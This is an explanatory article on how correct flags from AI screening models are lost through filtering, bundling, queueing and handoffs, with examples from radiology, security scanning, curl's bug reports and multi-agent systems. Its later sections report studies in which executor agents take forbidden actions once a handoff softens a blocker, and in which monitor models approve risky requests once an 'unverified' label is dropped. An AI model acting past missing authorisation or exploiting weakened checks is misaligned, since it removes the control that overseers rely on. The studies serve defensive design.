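# Lost flagged findings in AI pipelines with screening models and later reviewers

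## What it means for a flagged finding to be lost

Many AI systems work in stages. A screening model checks every incoming item, such as an X-ray, a code file or a chat conversation, and marks the few that may contain a problem. A reviewer, which can be a second model or a person, then examines the marked items and decides what should happen. The record passed from the screening model to the reviewer is called a flag. A lost flag is a correct flag that leads to no appropriate action. This can happen when a person or model drops the flag, leaves it unread, understates the problem, replaces the flag with a later result, or examines it and wrongly rejects it.

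Designers build systems this way because careful attention is limited. A company with millions of users, for example, cannot have staff read every conversation. The screening model can flag too much as long as later reviewers remove the false alarms. But those reviewers can also discard correct warnings, and small losses at each stage compound.

### Review and replacement

In the more familiar arrangement, which hospitals use for medical imaging, a reviewer rules on a screening model's flags. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a class of triage software that analyses scans and notifies clinicians of the urgent ones. Under that definition, the software leaves every scan in the normal reading queue, so if a notification is lost, a radiologist should still read the scan, only later. If a pipeline instead discards everything that isn't flagged, a finding whose flag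 is lost is never reviewed.

Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a software security scanner that does more filtering. It reads a company's code for vulnerabilities, re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it, filters out false positives, and rates the findings for severity and confidence. Engineers get a short ranked list and approve any fix themselves. A real vulnerability that the model wrongly disproved would presumably be missing from that list.

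Chat services use both automated systems and people to review content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that pick out suspect content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human review matters because automated systems can detect signals of concern without fully capturing intent. Reviewers can find a violation, dismiss the case as low risk, or send it up for closer examination, which is one form of escalation. Teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and hand work to one another, follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. One agent reviews, another summarises the review, and a third acts on the summary.

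In the other arrangement, called supersession, an authoritative output replaces a preliminary one that people may already have acted on. Radiology has formal rules for this. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, allows for a preliminary report that guides a patient's immediate care and will very likely be incomplete. The final report is the definitive record.

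A reviewer who opens a flag has to accept or reject it. But when a final output replaces a preliminary one, an earlier finding can be left out without anyone making a decision about it.

### Seven steps from finding to action

Suppose a doctor sends a 63-year-old man with a lingering cough for a chest X-ray, and he has an early lung cancer that shows as a faint shadow. For the warning to help him, it has to get through seven ordinary steps.

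1. Detect: the screening model analyses the image and picks out the shadow. If the shadow is too faint for the model, no flag ever exists.
2. Record: the software writes the flag, with the position of the shadow and the model's confidence. A record that contains only the word "abnormal" leaves the next reader to guess what the model found.
3. Route: the flag and its context go to the radiologist who will review it, and this transfer is the handoff. The flag can end up in the wrong department, or arrive without the detail that made it urgent.
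4. Read: the radiologist opens the flag. On a busy day it can sit unopened below a hundred others.
5. Decide: the radiologist compares the image with an older one, judges the shadow suspicious and records a disposition, here "confirmed, CT scan advised". A tired or merely unlucky reader can take the same shadow for an old scar and overrule the flag.
6. Act: the patient's own doctor receives the report and orders the scan. That doctor can also assume that the hospital has already booked it.
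7. Confirm: somebody checks that the scan took place, and only then closes the flag. Without the check, a failure at any earlier step can stay hidden until the patient falls ill.

A process that includes the seventh step is a closed loop. *Specifying pathway requirements for mobile outreach cancer testing before rollout* (2026) describes much the same sequence for the design of mobile cancer clinics, and adds that every result needs an owner. Ownership matters most at routing and action, where two people are most likely to each assume the other is responsible.

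*Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019), a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a case of this kind that didn't involve AI. A 76-year-old woman came to an emergency department with chest pain, and doctors diagnosed a heart attack. Her chest X-ray report, which identified a possible lung cancer, was ready 12 days after the X-ray, when she had already gone home. The X-ray report went to the emergency department, which had ordered the image. A letter and an email went to the heart team, and a copy of the letter went to her GP. The email arrived but nobody acted on it, and the letters never arrived. Three months later, her GP found the X-ray report while seeing her for weight loss and a cough. Doctors confirmed the cancer during a hospital stay, and she died just over two months afterwards.

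Detection and recording had both worked. The letters failed at routing, and the email got further but was no more effective. HSIB found that read receipts don't reliably show that anyone has taken in a result, and warned that even a deliberate acknowledgement does not guarantee action. Any account of where a flag went therefore needs to treat reading, deciding and acting as separate steps.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

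Three numbers describe how well a screen performs, and Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, give the standard medical definitions. Put in terms of flags, sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real problems that the screen marks. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unmarked. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real problems, and in software the usual word for it is precision. Take 10,000 invented X-rays, 60 of them from people with lung cancer:

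| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The screen flags 54 of the 60 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. It does not flag 8,946 of the 9,940 people without cancer, so its specificity is also 90%. But its positive predictive value is only 54 out of 1,048, or about 5%, which means roughly 19 in 20 flags are false alarms.

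This happens because the disease is rare. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid Covid tests with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 5 in 10,000 people are infected, 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected. When the researchers gave eight such problems to 86 physicians and students, between 65% and 93% answered incorrectly, depending on the problem.

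People typically trust a positive result too much, but seeing false alarms every day can lead a reviewer to trust it too little. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) compares an over-inclusive alert system to the boy who cried wolf, because doctors who receive too many alerts may start to ignore the urgent ones.

The table also shows the difference between a lost flag and a cancer the screening model missed. Six of the 60 cancers got no flag, and finding them would take a better screening model or a person who also reads the unmarked images. The other 54 were flagged. If nine of those flags are lost later, the pipeline finds 45 of the 60 cancers, and improving the screening model will not recover those nine. Both kinds of miss occur in practice. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 558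 lung cancers in an English trial of X-ray software. In 53 of them, the software had marked some abnormality but the radiology report was normal, and in 33 both were normal.

### Five fates of a flag

Once a flag exists, one of five things happens to it: somebody acts on it, a reviewer considers and rejects it, nobody reads it, it changes or drops out in transit, or a later output replaces it. A flag with any of the last four outcomes is not necessarily a lost flag, because it may have been wrong. Leaving a false alarm unread does no harm on that occasion, but the same process will also leave correct flags unread.

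A correctly flagged finding may still be followed up even if nobody reads the flag. An American study that HSIB cites found that doctors failed to acknowledge 36% of abnormal radiology results, but only 4% of those were lost to follow-up. Most of the patients evidently got their care some other way. Counting unacknowledged flags therefore overstates the losses, perhaps by a lot, but it still shows where the process depends on luck.

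Changes made to a finding as it is passed on are harder to spot, since the flag appears to have arrived. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a team of AI agents that has to send a summary to an outside vendor. The reviewing agent correctly notes that the security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. The word "approval" appears in the record at every stage, but the instruction to stop is lost. When the researchers passed the original finding on intact, no agent in the comparison took a forbidden action.

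Later outputs normally replace preliminary ones, which is usually good because the later output should be better. Replacement causes problems when the preliminary output was right, or when someone has already acted on it. The American College of Radiology asks radiologists to archive preliminary reports because someone may have acted on them, and to tell the treating doctor as soon as possible about any significant difference between the preliminary and final readings. Without the archived report, nobody could later work out whether the final report had corrected a mistake or dropped a true finding.

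The last case is rejection. A rejected flag is lost only if it was correct, which the reviewer does not know when deciding. Rejecting false alarms is the reviewer's job, and in the table above a perfect reviewer would reject 994 of the 1,048 flags. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence of lost flags.

### How wrong rejections come to light

Evidence of whether a dismissed finding was real has to come from another source, usually later. Much of the best outcome evidence on lost flags is medical because patients come back. A cancer that a reader dismissed will often grow, cause symptoms or show up at the next screening, and someone will record it.

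In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used stored mammograms from 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the second of two human readers with an AI tool. Pairs of readers then settled disagreements, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed the cases that both the human reader and the AI had marked for recall. This arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, or roughly 3,900 fewer women recalled unnecessarily. The pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

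The original screening had found only 13 of those 93 cancers. Another 28 were found through symptoms between screening rounds, and 52 at the next round, about three years later. A study that ended on the day of screening would have counted 80 of the 93 rejections as correct.

Follow-up does not always show whether a flag was correct, because a cancer that appears three years later may have been invisible or absent when the AI marked the image. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the true site of the tumour for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had not located the cancer correctly. The number of lost flags depends heavily on whether a flag on the right woman but the wrong spot is defined as correct. A reader who wrongly rejected a flag was not necessarily careless, since the evidence available at the time may have favoured rejection.

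Other fields mostly lack even this imperfect record. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, explains how this gap can make a system look better than it is. If a pipeline deletes the findings that look most likely to be wrong, its precision goes up, but the report doesn't show how many of the deleted findings were real defects. A dismissed bug gets no scheduled follow-up. It comes to light if another engineer happens to find it or an attacker exploits it, and even then someone has to connect it with the old finding. Dismissed flags about chat users have the same problem. Most people flagged by a classifier also never do anything harmful, so a year without incident is weak evidence that the dismissal was sound.

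Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the correct answer in advance, as Sun and colleagues did when they wrote tasks with a known missing approval. They could then identify exactly when a correct finding stopped having an effect, without waiting for the truth to emerge. But the tasks were synthetic, and such results are more reliable evidence of how a flag can be lost than of how often this happens in a working company.

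## Cutting the number of flags to what reviewers can read

Reviewers can only rule on flags they have time to open, and a sensitive screen easily produces more than that. Designers usually respond by making the screen stricter, adding a second model to filter its flags, grouping similar flags, or letting the flags queue. All of these methods lose some real findings before a reviewer sees them. They can still be worthwhile, because overloaded reviewers lose findings too.

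### What gets through the whole pipeline

The end-to-end yield of a pipeline is the share of real problems that lead to appropriate action. It is the product of the shares kept at each stage:

yield = P(flagged) × P(read, if flagged) × P(accepted, if read) × P(acted on, if accepted)

All four shares count only real problems, and each is conditional on the stage before. For example, P(accepted, if read) is the share of true flags opened by reviewers that they accept. A filter between the screen and the reviewers adds one more factor.

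An invented company screens 100,000 items a day, of which 100 are real problems. Its screening model flags 95% of the problems and 2% of the harmless items, which gives 95 true flags and 1,998 false ones. The reviewers read flags in order of arrival and can read 1,500 a day, or about 72% of them. They never get to the rest. If the true flags arrive evenly through the day, the reviewers read about 68 of the 95. They accept 90% of those, and 85% of the accepted flags lead to action, so about 52 of the 100 problems get dealt with.

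Now the company adds a filter that keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 80% of the false ones. The filter deletes nine or ten real findings, but it leaves only 485 flags. The reviewers can read all of them, so the number of problems dealt with rises to about 65.

| | No filter | Filter deletes flags | Filter only ranks flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags waiting for review | 2,093 | 485 | 2,093 |
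| Flags read | 1,500 | 485 | 1,500 |
| True flags read | 68 | 86 | 91 |
| True flags accepted | 61 | 77 | 82 |
| Real problems acted on | 52 | 65 | 70 |

So a filter that discards one real finding in ten can raise the number of real findings that reviewers read by a quarter. Without the filter, 27 true flags went unread only because they arrived late in the day.

How much the filter helps depends on how overloaded the reviewers are. If they can read everything it leaves, it helps only when it keeps a larger share of the true flags than they would have reached without it. Here the filter keeps 90%, and the reviewers would have reached 72%. If they could read more than about 1,884 flags a day, they would reach over 90% on their own, and the filter would do harm. Reviewers with time for all 2,093 would deal with about 73 problems without the filter and 65 with it. If the reviewers are still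 overloaded after filtering, the filter only needs to remove a larger share of the false flags than of the true ones to help.

These calculations also count every problem as equally serious. A filter that loses only 10% of true flags is a poor choice if that 10% contains the worst cases.

In the last column of the table, the company runs the same filter but deletes nothing, an option that designers may overlook. Reviewers first read the 485 flags the filter would have kept, then spend the rest of their day on the ones it would have deleted. They find about six more true flags, and about 70 problems get dealt with. Deletion makes sense if the company wants to save money on reading, but reviewers who will read all day anyway do better with a ranking.

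### Why separate measurements don't multiply

The figure of 65 assumes that reviewers accept 90% of whichever true flags the filter passes on. This may well be wrong, because some real problems are faint or ambiguous, and the filter and the reviewer may both wrongly reject them.

If the nine or ten true flags that the filter deletes are the same ones the reviewers would have rejected, the reviewers accept every true flag they get, and about 73 problems lead to action, as many as without the filter. If the filter deletes only flags that the reviewers would have accepted, the total is just under 65. A team that measured the filter and the reviewers separately, each on all 95 true flags, would get 90% for both in either case and could not tell the two cases apart.

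When stages in a row fail on the same cases, multiplying their separate success rates makes the pipeline look worse than it is. When one model backs up another, such shared failures mean that multiplying their miss rates makes the pipeline look better than it is. Suppose two models each miss 10% of real problems and either can raise a flag. Both would miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but if they miss the same problems, the backup adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%.

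Language models tend to share errors. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, cites research by Kim and colleagues in which models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, with more overlap among more capable models. It is safer to measure the yield by following one set of known problems through every stage and recording where each drops out.

### Stricter thresholds and second models

Most screens give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also flags more harmless items. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how large this trade-off can be in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*. They gave 200 test cases from web applications, 87 with real flaws and 113 without, to a conventional security scanner and to six language models working alone. The scanner flagged 70 of the real flaws and 21 harmless cases.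 The language models found between 83 and 87 of the flaws but also flagged between 56 and 96 of the harmless cases. In a real application, where harmless requests vastly outnumber successful attacks, false-alarm rates like these would produce more flags than reviewers could read.

A stricter threshold can reduce the flags to the same number as a filter. If the invented company raised its threshold until the screen had 85% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the reviewers would get about 585 flags and deal with about 65 problems. But the ten additional problems below the threshold would never be flagged. A filter at least leaves a list of the flags it deleted, which somebody can sample later to look for mistakes.

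A second model can filter flags well because it only has to judge a specific claim about a specific piece of code, not search a whole program for flaws. Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026), in *QASecClaw*, tested this arrangement on 2,740 small Java programs from a public benchmark, 1,415 of which contain a vulnerability. Semgrep, a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in source code, correctly flagged 1,273 of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 560 safe ones. A language model then read the code behind each flag and kept 1,233 of the true flags but only 64 of the false ones.

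The filter removed 496 false flags and lost 40 true ones. Of those 40, 33 were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes data from users with data it treats as safe. The share of these flaws found fell from 82% to 42%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that these flaws depend on an application's design and security policy, which may not be clear from the code alone. A company that looked only at the overall loss of 3% would not notice that its filter was deleting about half of its correct warnings about trust boundary violations.

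If the filter model timed out or returned an unreadable answer, the researchers' software kept every flag in the batch. This is called failing open, and it happened to roughly 10 to 15 of about 122 batches, mostly because of network trouble. A filter that failed closed would have deleted those flags without anyone having judged them. Ameen and colleagues regard their overall result as conservative because the failed batches also kept false flags that a working filter might have removed. The exception is the share of true flags kept, which may be slightly too high because the filter never judged the true flags in those batches. The programs were also synthetic, with about as many vulnerable as safe ones.

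Successive filters remove more false alarms, but they make it harder to know how many real defects are also lost. Agarwal ran about 171 suspected defects, mostly in security software, through several rounds of AI agents instructed to refute them. The agents rejected about 79%. Several of the rest became officially recognised vulnerabilities, but Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the agents rejected.

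At least one real defect, an overflow in the widely used colour-management library lcms2, nearly disappeared this way. The agents rejected it unanimously because they believed an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, assigned to look for ways to make the attack practical, found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes. In the opposite mistake, ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which a single test of the running software disproved. Agreement between models with similar training is weak evidence in either direction. These cases come from one researcher's own campaign and were reconstructed afterwards, so they show that such errors happen but give little indication of how often.

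### One decision for a whole group

Bundling flags can lose real findings, although it looks safer than filtering because nothing seems to get deleted. Scanners routinely bundle their flags. Burp Suite Professional, the scanner that Sun, Yao and colleagues used, sends trial attacks to a web application, records each response that suggests a weakness, and groups these detections into alerts by web address. One alert can contain many detections, some real and some false, and a reviewer who gets one decision per alert has to keep or discard them all.

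The mathematics is short. Suppose alert *j* contains *p_j* real findings and *f_j* false ones, and let *x_j* be 1 if the reviewer discards the alert and 0 if the reviewer keeps it. Then:

false findings removed = Σ *x_j f_j*

real findings lost = Σ *x_j p_j*

The same *x_j* appears in both sums, so discarding an alert that contains four false findings and six real ones removes all ten. Only an alert with no real findings can be discarded without losing real ones.

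If the reviewer decides on each detection separately, this constraint disappears. The reviewer can still reproduce any set of group decisions by giving every detection in a group the same verdict, and can also reach results that no group decision allows. The paper writes this as F_alert ⊆ F_case, meaning that every combination of false findings removed and real findings kept that is possible when deciding by alert is also possible when deciding by case. The argument is correct, but it only concerns what is possible. A model can judge individual cases badly enough to do worse than a sensible group decision, so experiments are needed to measure any benefit.

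In the experiment, Burp's 91 detections, 70 real and 21 false, fell into about 30 alerts. The 21 false detections were in about five alerts, which also contained many real ones. Six language models checked the detections alert by alert, using several styles of prompt. For the case-by-case method, the researchers' software rebuilt the web request behind each detection, sent it again and gave the model the new response. The case-by-case results below come from one model, GLM-4.

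| Method | Real findings kept (of 70) | False findings removed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 70 | 0 |
| By alert, lenient result | 61 | 5 |
| By alert, most false findings removed | 45 | 9 |
| By case, basic prompt | 48 | 10 |
| By case, detailed prompt | 54 | 10 |

Making one decision per alert removed nine false findings but also 25 real ones. Checking by case with a basic prompt removed one more false finding and kept three more real ones. The detailed prompt, which told the model where on the page to look for evidence of each type of flaw, kept another six real findings. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and all of these rates are very uncertain because there were only 21 false findings.

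The alert-level rows deserve some caution. Six combinations of model and prompt discarded different numbers of alerts, from 3 to 13, yet the paper gives exactly the same rates for all six, without explanation.

Part of the improvement came from fresh evidence. The model removed 10 false findings when it judged each case from a new response, and 7 when it used the scanner's stored response. But judging by case still did better in a separate comparison that used the same prompt and changed only the size of the decision unit.

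Even the best method was not a good filter by the standard of the worked example. It kept 77% of the real findings, so it would help only a team with time to read fewer than about 70 of the 91 findings. The model discarded 23 of the 30 reports of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. Thirteen of those 23 were real, and the other ten were the only false findings it removed. A database error message can come from a real injection or from a harmless input that happens to contain a fragment of database code. The two look much the same in the response, so even a model that judges each case separately needs more evidence to tell them apart. For two other types of flaw, the model kept all 41 findings, five of which were false.

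Sun, Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise with ZAP, a free scanner that groups its findings differently, and found that it also mixed real and false findings. ZAP reported 55 real findings and 27 false ones, and 26 of the false ones were in groups that also held between 4 and 19 real findings. No alert-level filter could have removed any of those 26 without also removing real findings. Case-by-case checking removed eight false findings and kept 48 of the 55 real ones.

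It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Both test applications, Damn Vulnerable Web Application and WebGoat, are deliberately insecure programs for teaching, and the models may have seen their flaws in training. The detailed prompt also included advice about an error page specific to WebGoat. Without that advice, the model removed only 5 of the 21 false findings. A commercial website would have different error pages and probably far fewer real flaws in each group.

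Grouping flagged findings saves reviewers a great deal of reading and is harmless when the findings are duplicates. When they aren't, the harm comes from recording one verdict for the whole group. A system can show a reviewer the group and still record a separate verdict for each finding.

### Queues and the flags at the back

The flags that remain after filtering and grouping go into a queue. Suppose the invented company has no filter, gets 2,093 flags a day, reads 1,500, and now carries the rest over to the next day.

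Under first come, first served, reviewers eventually reach every flag, but the backlog grows by 593 a day. After a month, nearly 18,000 flags are waiting, and a new one takes about 12 days to reach a reviewer, however urgent it is. This is tolerable if delay does little harm, but for a brain bleed or an attack in progress, a 12-day wait is as bad as no review.

Ranking by severity protects the urgent cases. If 1,400 of the day's flags are high-ranked, reviewers read all of them that day and have time for 100 of the 693 others. But if the number of high-ranked flags rises to 1,500 a day, reviewers never open the low-ranked ones, because new urgent flags go ahead of them every morning. Computer scientists call this starvation. It is easy to overlook because the low-ranked flags stay open in the system, so they do not count as reviewer errors, and the urgent queue shows no backlog.

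A severity ranking also depends on accurate severity labels. In Agarwal's campaign, closer review lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases measured. If most reporters exaggerate, the top rank fills up, the queue goes back to first come, first served, and findings described more modestly go unreviewed. Understated labels are rarer but worse for the individual flag, because they put a serious problem in the part of the queue that nobody reaches.

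The usual protection is an age limit, which moves a flag to the front regardless of its rank once it has waited for, say, seven days. This works well when the overload is temporary, because reviewers catch up in quieter weeks and no flag has to wait much beyond the limit. It can't fix a permanent shortage of reviewing time. At the invented company, about 700 low-ranked flags would soon come due every day, and reading them would leave time for only about 800 of the 1,400 urgent ones, so the rule would move the losses from low-ranked flags to urgent ones.

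Queue rules don't give reviewers more time to read. With an age limit, though, a manager can see the shortage by counting overdue flags, and can then add reviewers or improve the filter. Some systems instead close flags automatically when they reach a certain age. That keeps the queue short, but it makes flags that nobody read look as if a reviewer had decided on them.

### Overload at curl and HackerOne

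Open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept security reports from anyone, have had to make these choices in public. curl, a free program and software library for transferring data, has perhaps 30 billion installations, and a small team checks every reported vulnerability. On January 31, 2026, the project ended its long-running bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to Agarwal, AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities below 5%.

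The curl project now receives few worthless AI reports, though people still cite it as a victim of them. It had moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform that handles them for many organisations, to the code-hosting site GitHub, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that a mistake and reversed it. When reporting resumed on HackerOne in March, almost all the junk had gone. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15 or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, while reports arrived at roughly double the 2025 rate. By May, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, counted more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. He was spending almost all of his working days on them, and warned that the backlog grows if the team doesn't clear reports about as fast as they come in.

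This overload differs from the one in the worked example. There, 95% of the flags were false, so a filter could delete most of them with little loss. At curl, about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs and others were confirmed vulnerabilities, so more than half pointed to something real. A perfect filter for false reports would still leave the team with much of its work. Stenberg also doesn't think the project can ignore reports just because an AI wrote them, since that would leave users exposed to real flaws.

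HackerOne described a similar shift when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty on March 27, 2026. The programme had used pooled donations since 2013 to pay for flaws found in open-source software. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research was expanding discovery, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Agarwal attributes the pause to submissions overwhelming triage, the first sorting of reports, but HackerOne's explanation concerns the capacity to fix flaws.

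The pause stopped payments but did not close the route for reports. Under the programme's earlier rules, a researcher could claim a reward only after the software project had fixed and published the flaw. Node.js, which lost its rewards this way, says in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it still accepts and triages reports as before. Some researchers may now look for flaws elsewhere or stop looking, but neither organisation gives figures on this.

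Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, stopped taking new submissions to its *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* on September 11, 2026. The program is due to reopen in early 2027, and until then it invites reports of critical flaws only. Mozilla gives no reason, so overload is only a guess. For less serious findings, the pause has the same effect as a very high threshold, because there is no queue for them to enter.

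curl went further for a month. Its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) describes the break as a great relief, with no emergency during it and almost no downside for the people involved. Someone did send a report to his private address, and he ignored it. He conceded that nobody could yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, and he expected a rush of delayed reports in August.

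On October 26, the project split its queue. Reporters now file flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub and send only high and critical ones through the private channel. Stenberg says the exhausted team needs the change to survive, and he hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the public reports. Serious reports stay private because attackers can read the public ones too. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity, so the private queue should be short. A separate queue for serious reports is clearly useful because they can require quick action. In September, before the split, the team confirmed a rare high-severity flaw within hours of the report and moved its next release up by two weeks.

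The arrangement relies on reporters to judge severity, and Stenberg finds both AI tools and people poor at it. He considers the risk of understatement low because reporters almost never play down a flaw. Exaggeration is common. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a November batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

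By the time Stenberg wrote about the batch, the team had given an initial verdict on all 45, but 11 of the bugs were still waiting for attention. The project is also raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which moves more reports into the ordinary bug list. Stenberg says this is because many of these reports describe combinations of options that no real user is likely to try.

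## Passing a flag from one AI agent to the next

In a team of AI agents, one agent often confirms a flag and another acts on it. The first agent writes a summary, a plan or a note, and the second works from this text without seeing the original documents. This saves a lot of repeated reading, but if the text understates the finding, the second agent can't check it against the originals.

### Mentioning a problem and being bound by it

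The missing security approval for the vendor document, described earlier, is an example of a blocker, a finding that rules out an action until somebody meets a condition. Once the handoff described the approval as a formality, the next agent could still see that it was missing but was no longer bound to wait for it.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens under different kinds of rewriting. A reviewer agent that could see the full policy identified the blocker, and a model then wrote the handoff. An executor agent that could see the handoff but not the policy chose from a fixed list of actions. The tasks were office requests such as exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents or changing an audit log. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 main runs, and the permissions never changed, so neither a missed blocker nor a late approval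 can explain a forbidden action.

In the control runs, the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged. In the others, the model rewrote it in one of five ways:

| Rewriting | What it does | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | Summarises the finding over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
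| Convergence | Repeats that the risk is low until the objection seems settled | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Puts the plan first and treats the blocker as an adjustment to it | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Cites a similar past case in place of a current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A handoff counted as weakened if it turned the blocker into a caveat, postponed it, left it out, or dropped details the next agent needed. The table gives one version of each rewrite. Three other versions weakened the blocker in only about a third of runs but still led to forbidden actions in 25% to 31%.

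Multihop compression damaged almost every handoff, but ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This is probably because compression mostly removes information, while a deferral can read like permission. In one example, a memory note looked like an authorisation and left the next agent to get approval, without naming anyone responsible. Human and AI teams both have trouble with duties that aren't assigned to anyone in particular. A problem related to convergence is the loss of dissent when several agents write a joint answer.

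The forbidden-action rates depend heavily on the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop at an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-binding. Once a rewrite had turned the blocker into a caveat, nothing else in the pipeline would have stopped the executor. The rates therefore describe a pipeline without a second check, and an executor that trusted the handoff less would take fewer forbidden actions.

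### Four fields that keep a blocker binding

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. For the vendor document, they would be:

- **Stop status:** do not send the summary.
- **Unmet condition:** security review has not approved it.
- **Who can resolve it:** the security reviewers.
- **Permitted alternative:** ask them for approval.

To find out whether these fields matter, the researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and added some or all of the missing information. Two executor set-ups then acted on each version, which gives 128 runs per row:

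| Version | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |
| No repair, but executor told to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The version without the permitted alternative kept the handoff's old recommended action and still led to no forbidden actions. This suggests that the new recommendation, which came with restoring all four fields, doesn't explain the result.

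A separate test added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Without an added field, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the unmet condition reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding only the stop status reduced it to zero. An agent that reads "approval is missing" still has to decide whether that means it should stop, and under these instructions it usually concluded that it could go ahead.

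In this experiment, the stop label was enough without the other three fields because success only meant avoiding one action. In a working company, an agent that receives only a stop label doesn't know what would lift it or whom to ask. The work then stalls, or somebody eventually decides that the label must be out of date.

The remedy in the last row of the table changed only the executor's instructions, asking it to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions nearly disappeared, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Stricter versions of the check, including one that told the executor to request human approval, reduced forbidden actions to zero.

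Other agents may read the same handoff later, when they plan the next task, update a shared memory or audit the decision. If they don't make the same check, they start from a record in which the approval is optional. A company that tested only final actions would miss this risk and conclude that the pipeline works. The same files led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs with one set of instructions and 1.6% with another, so a good result with one executor is weak evidence that the next will do as well.

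Damage can also build up before anything visibly goes wrong. When Sun and colleagues compared several degrees of compression, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them, and the rate of forbidden actions rose to 54.2%. A team that watched only the actions would have missed the warning that inspecting the handoffs would have given at the light-summary stage.

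Both remedies are worth having. The authorisation check requires one instruction and also protects against a summariser deleting a blocker entirely, provided the executor can look up the permission. Repairing the record helps every later reader.

### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

Some flags are doubts about a claim. For example, an agent may report that an action is authorised but add that nobody has confirmed this. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when the claim is passed on without the doubt.

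Hu wrote 40 requests that are reasonable with real permission and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, and 16 routine requests that should be approved. A reviewing model, called the monitor, read a note claiming that the request was authorised, then approved or refused it. The note either was marked "UNVERIFIED" and attributed the claim to another agent, or gave only the claim. Removing the label and the attribution raised approval of risky requests from 5% to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 48% to almost 100% on GPT-4o-mini.

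The label had little effect on other monitors. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky requests when the note made no claim about authorisation, but 99% when the note included a claim clearly marked as unverified. Passing the label on intact would therefore make no difference with a monitor like this.

Hu then checked whether ordinary components lose the label without an attack. Two stronger models read 60 summaries and 250 notes that models had shortened for storage in memory, and judged whether a reader would still understand that the claim was unverified.

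| Component | Meaning lost | Lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Five summarisers | 10–13% | 17% |
| Memory, Mistral-7B | 36% | 56% |
| Memory, Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 46% |
| Memory, Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 84% |
| Memory, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 78% |
| Memory, Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 90% |

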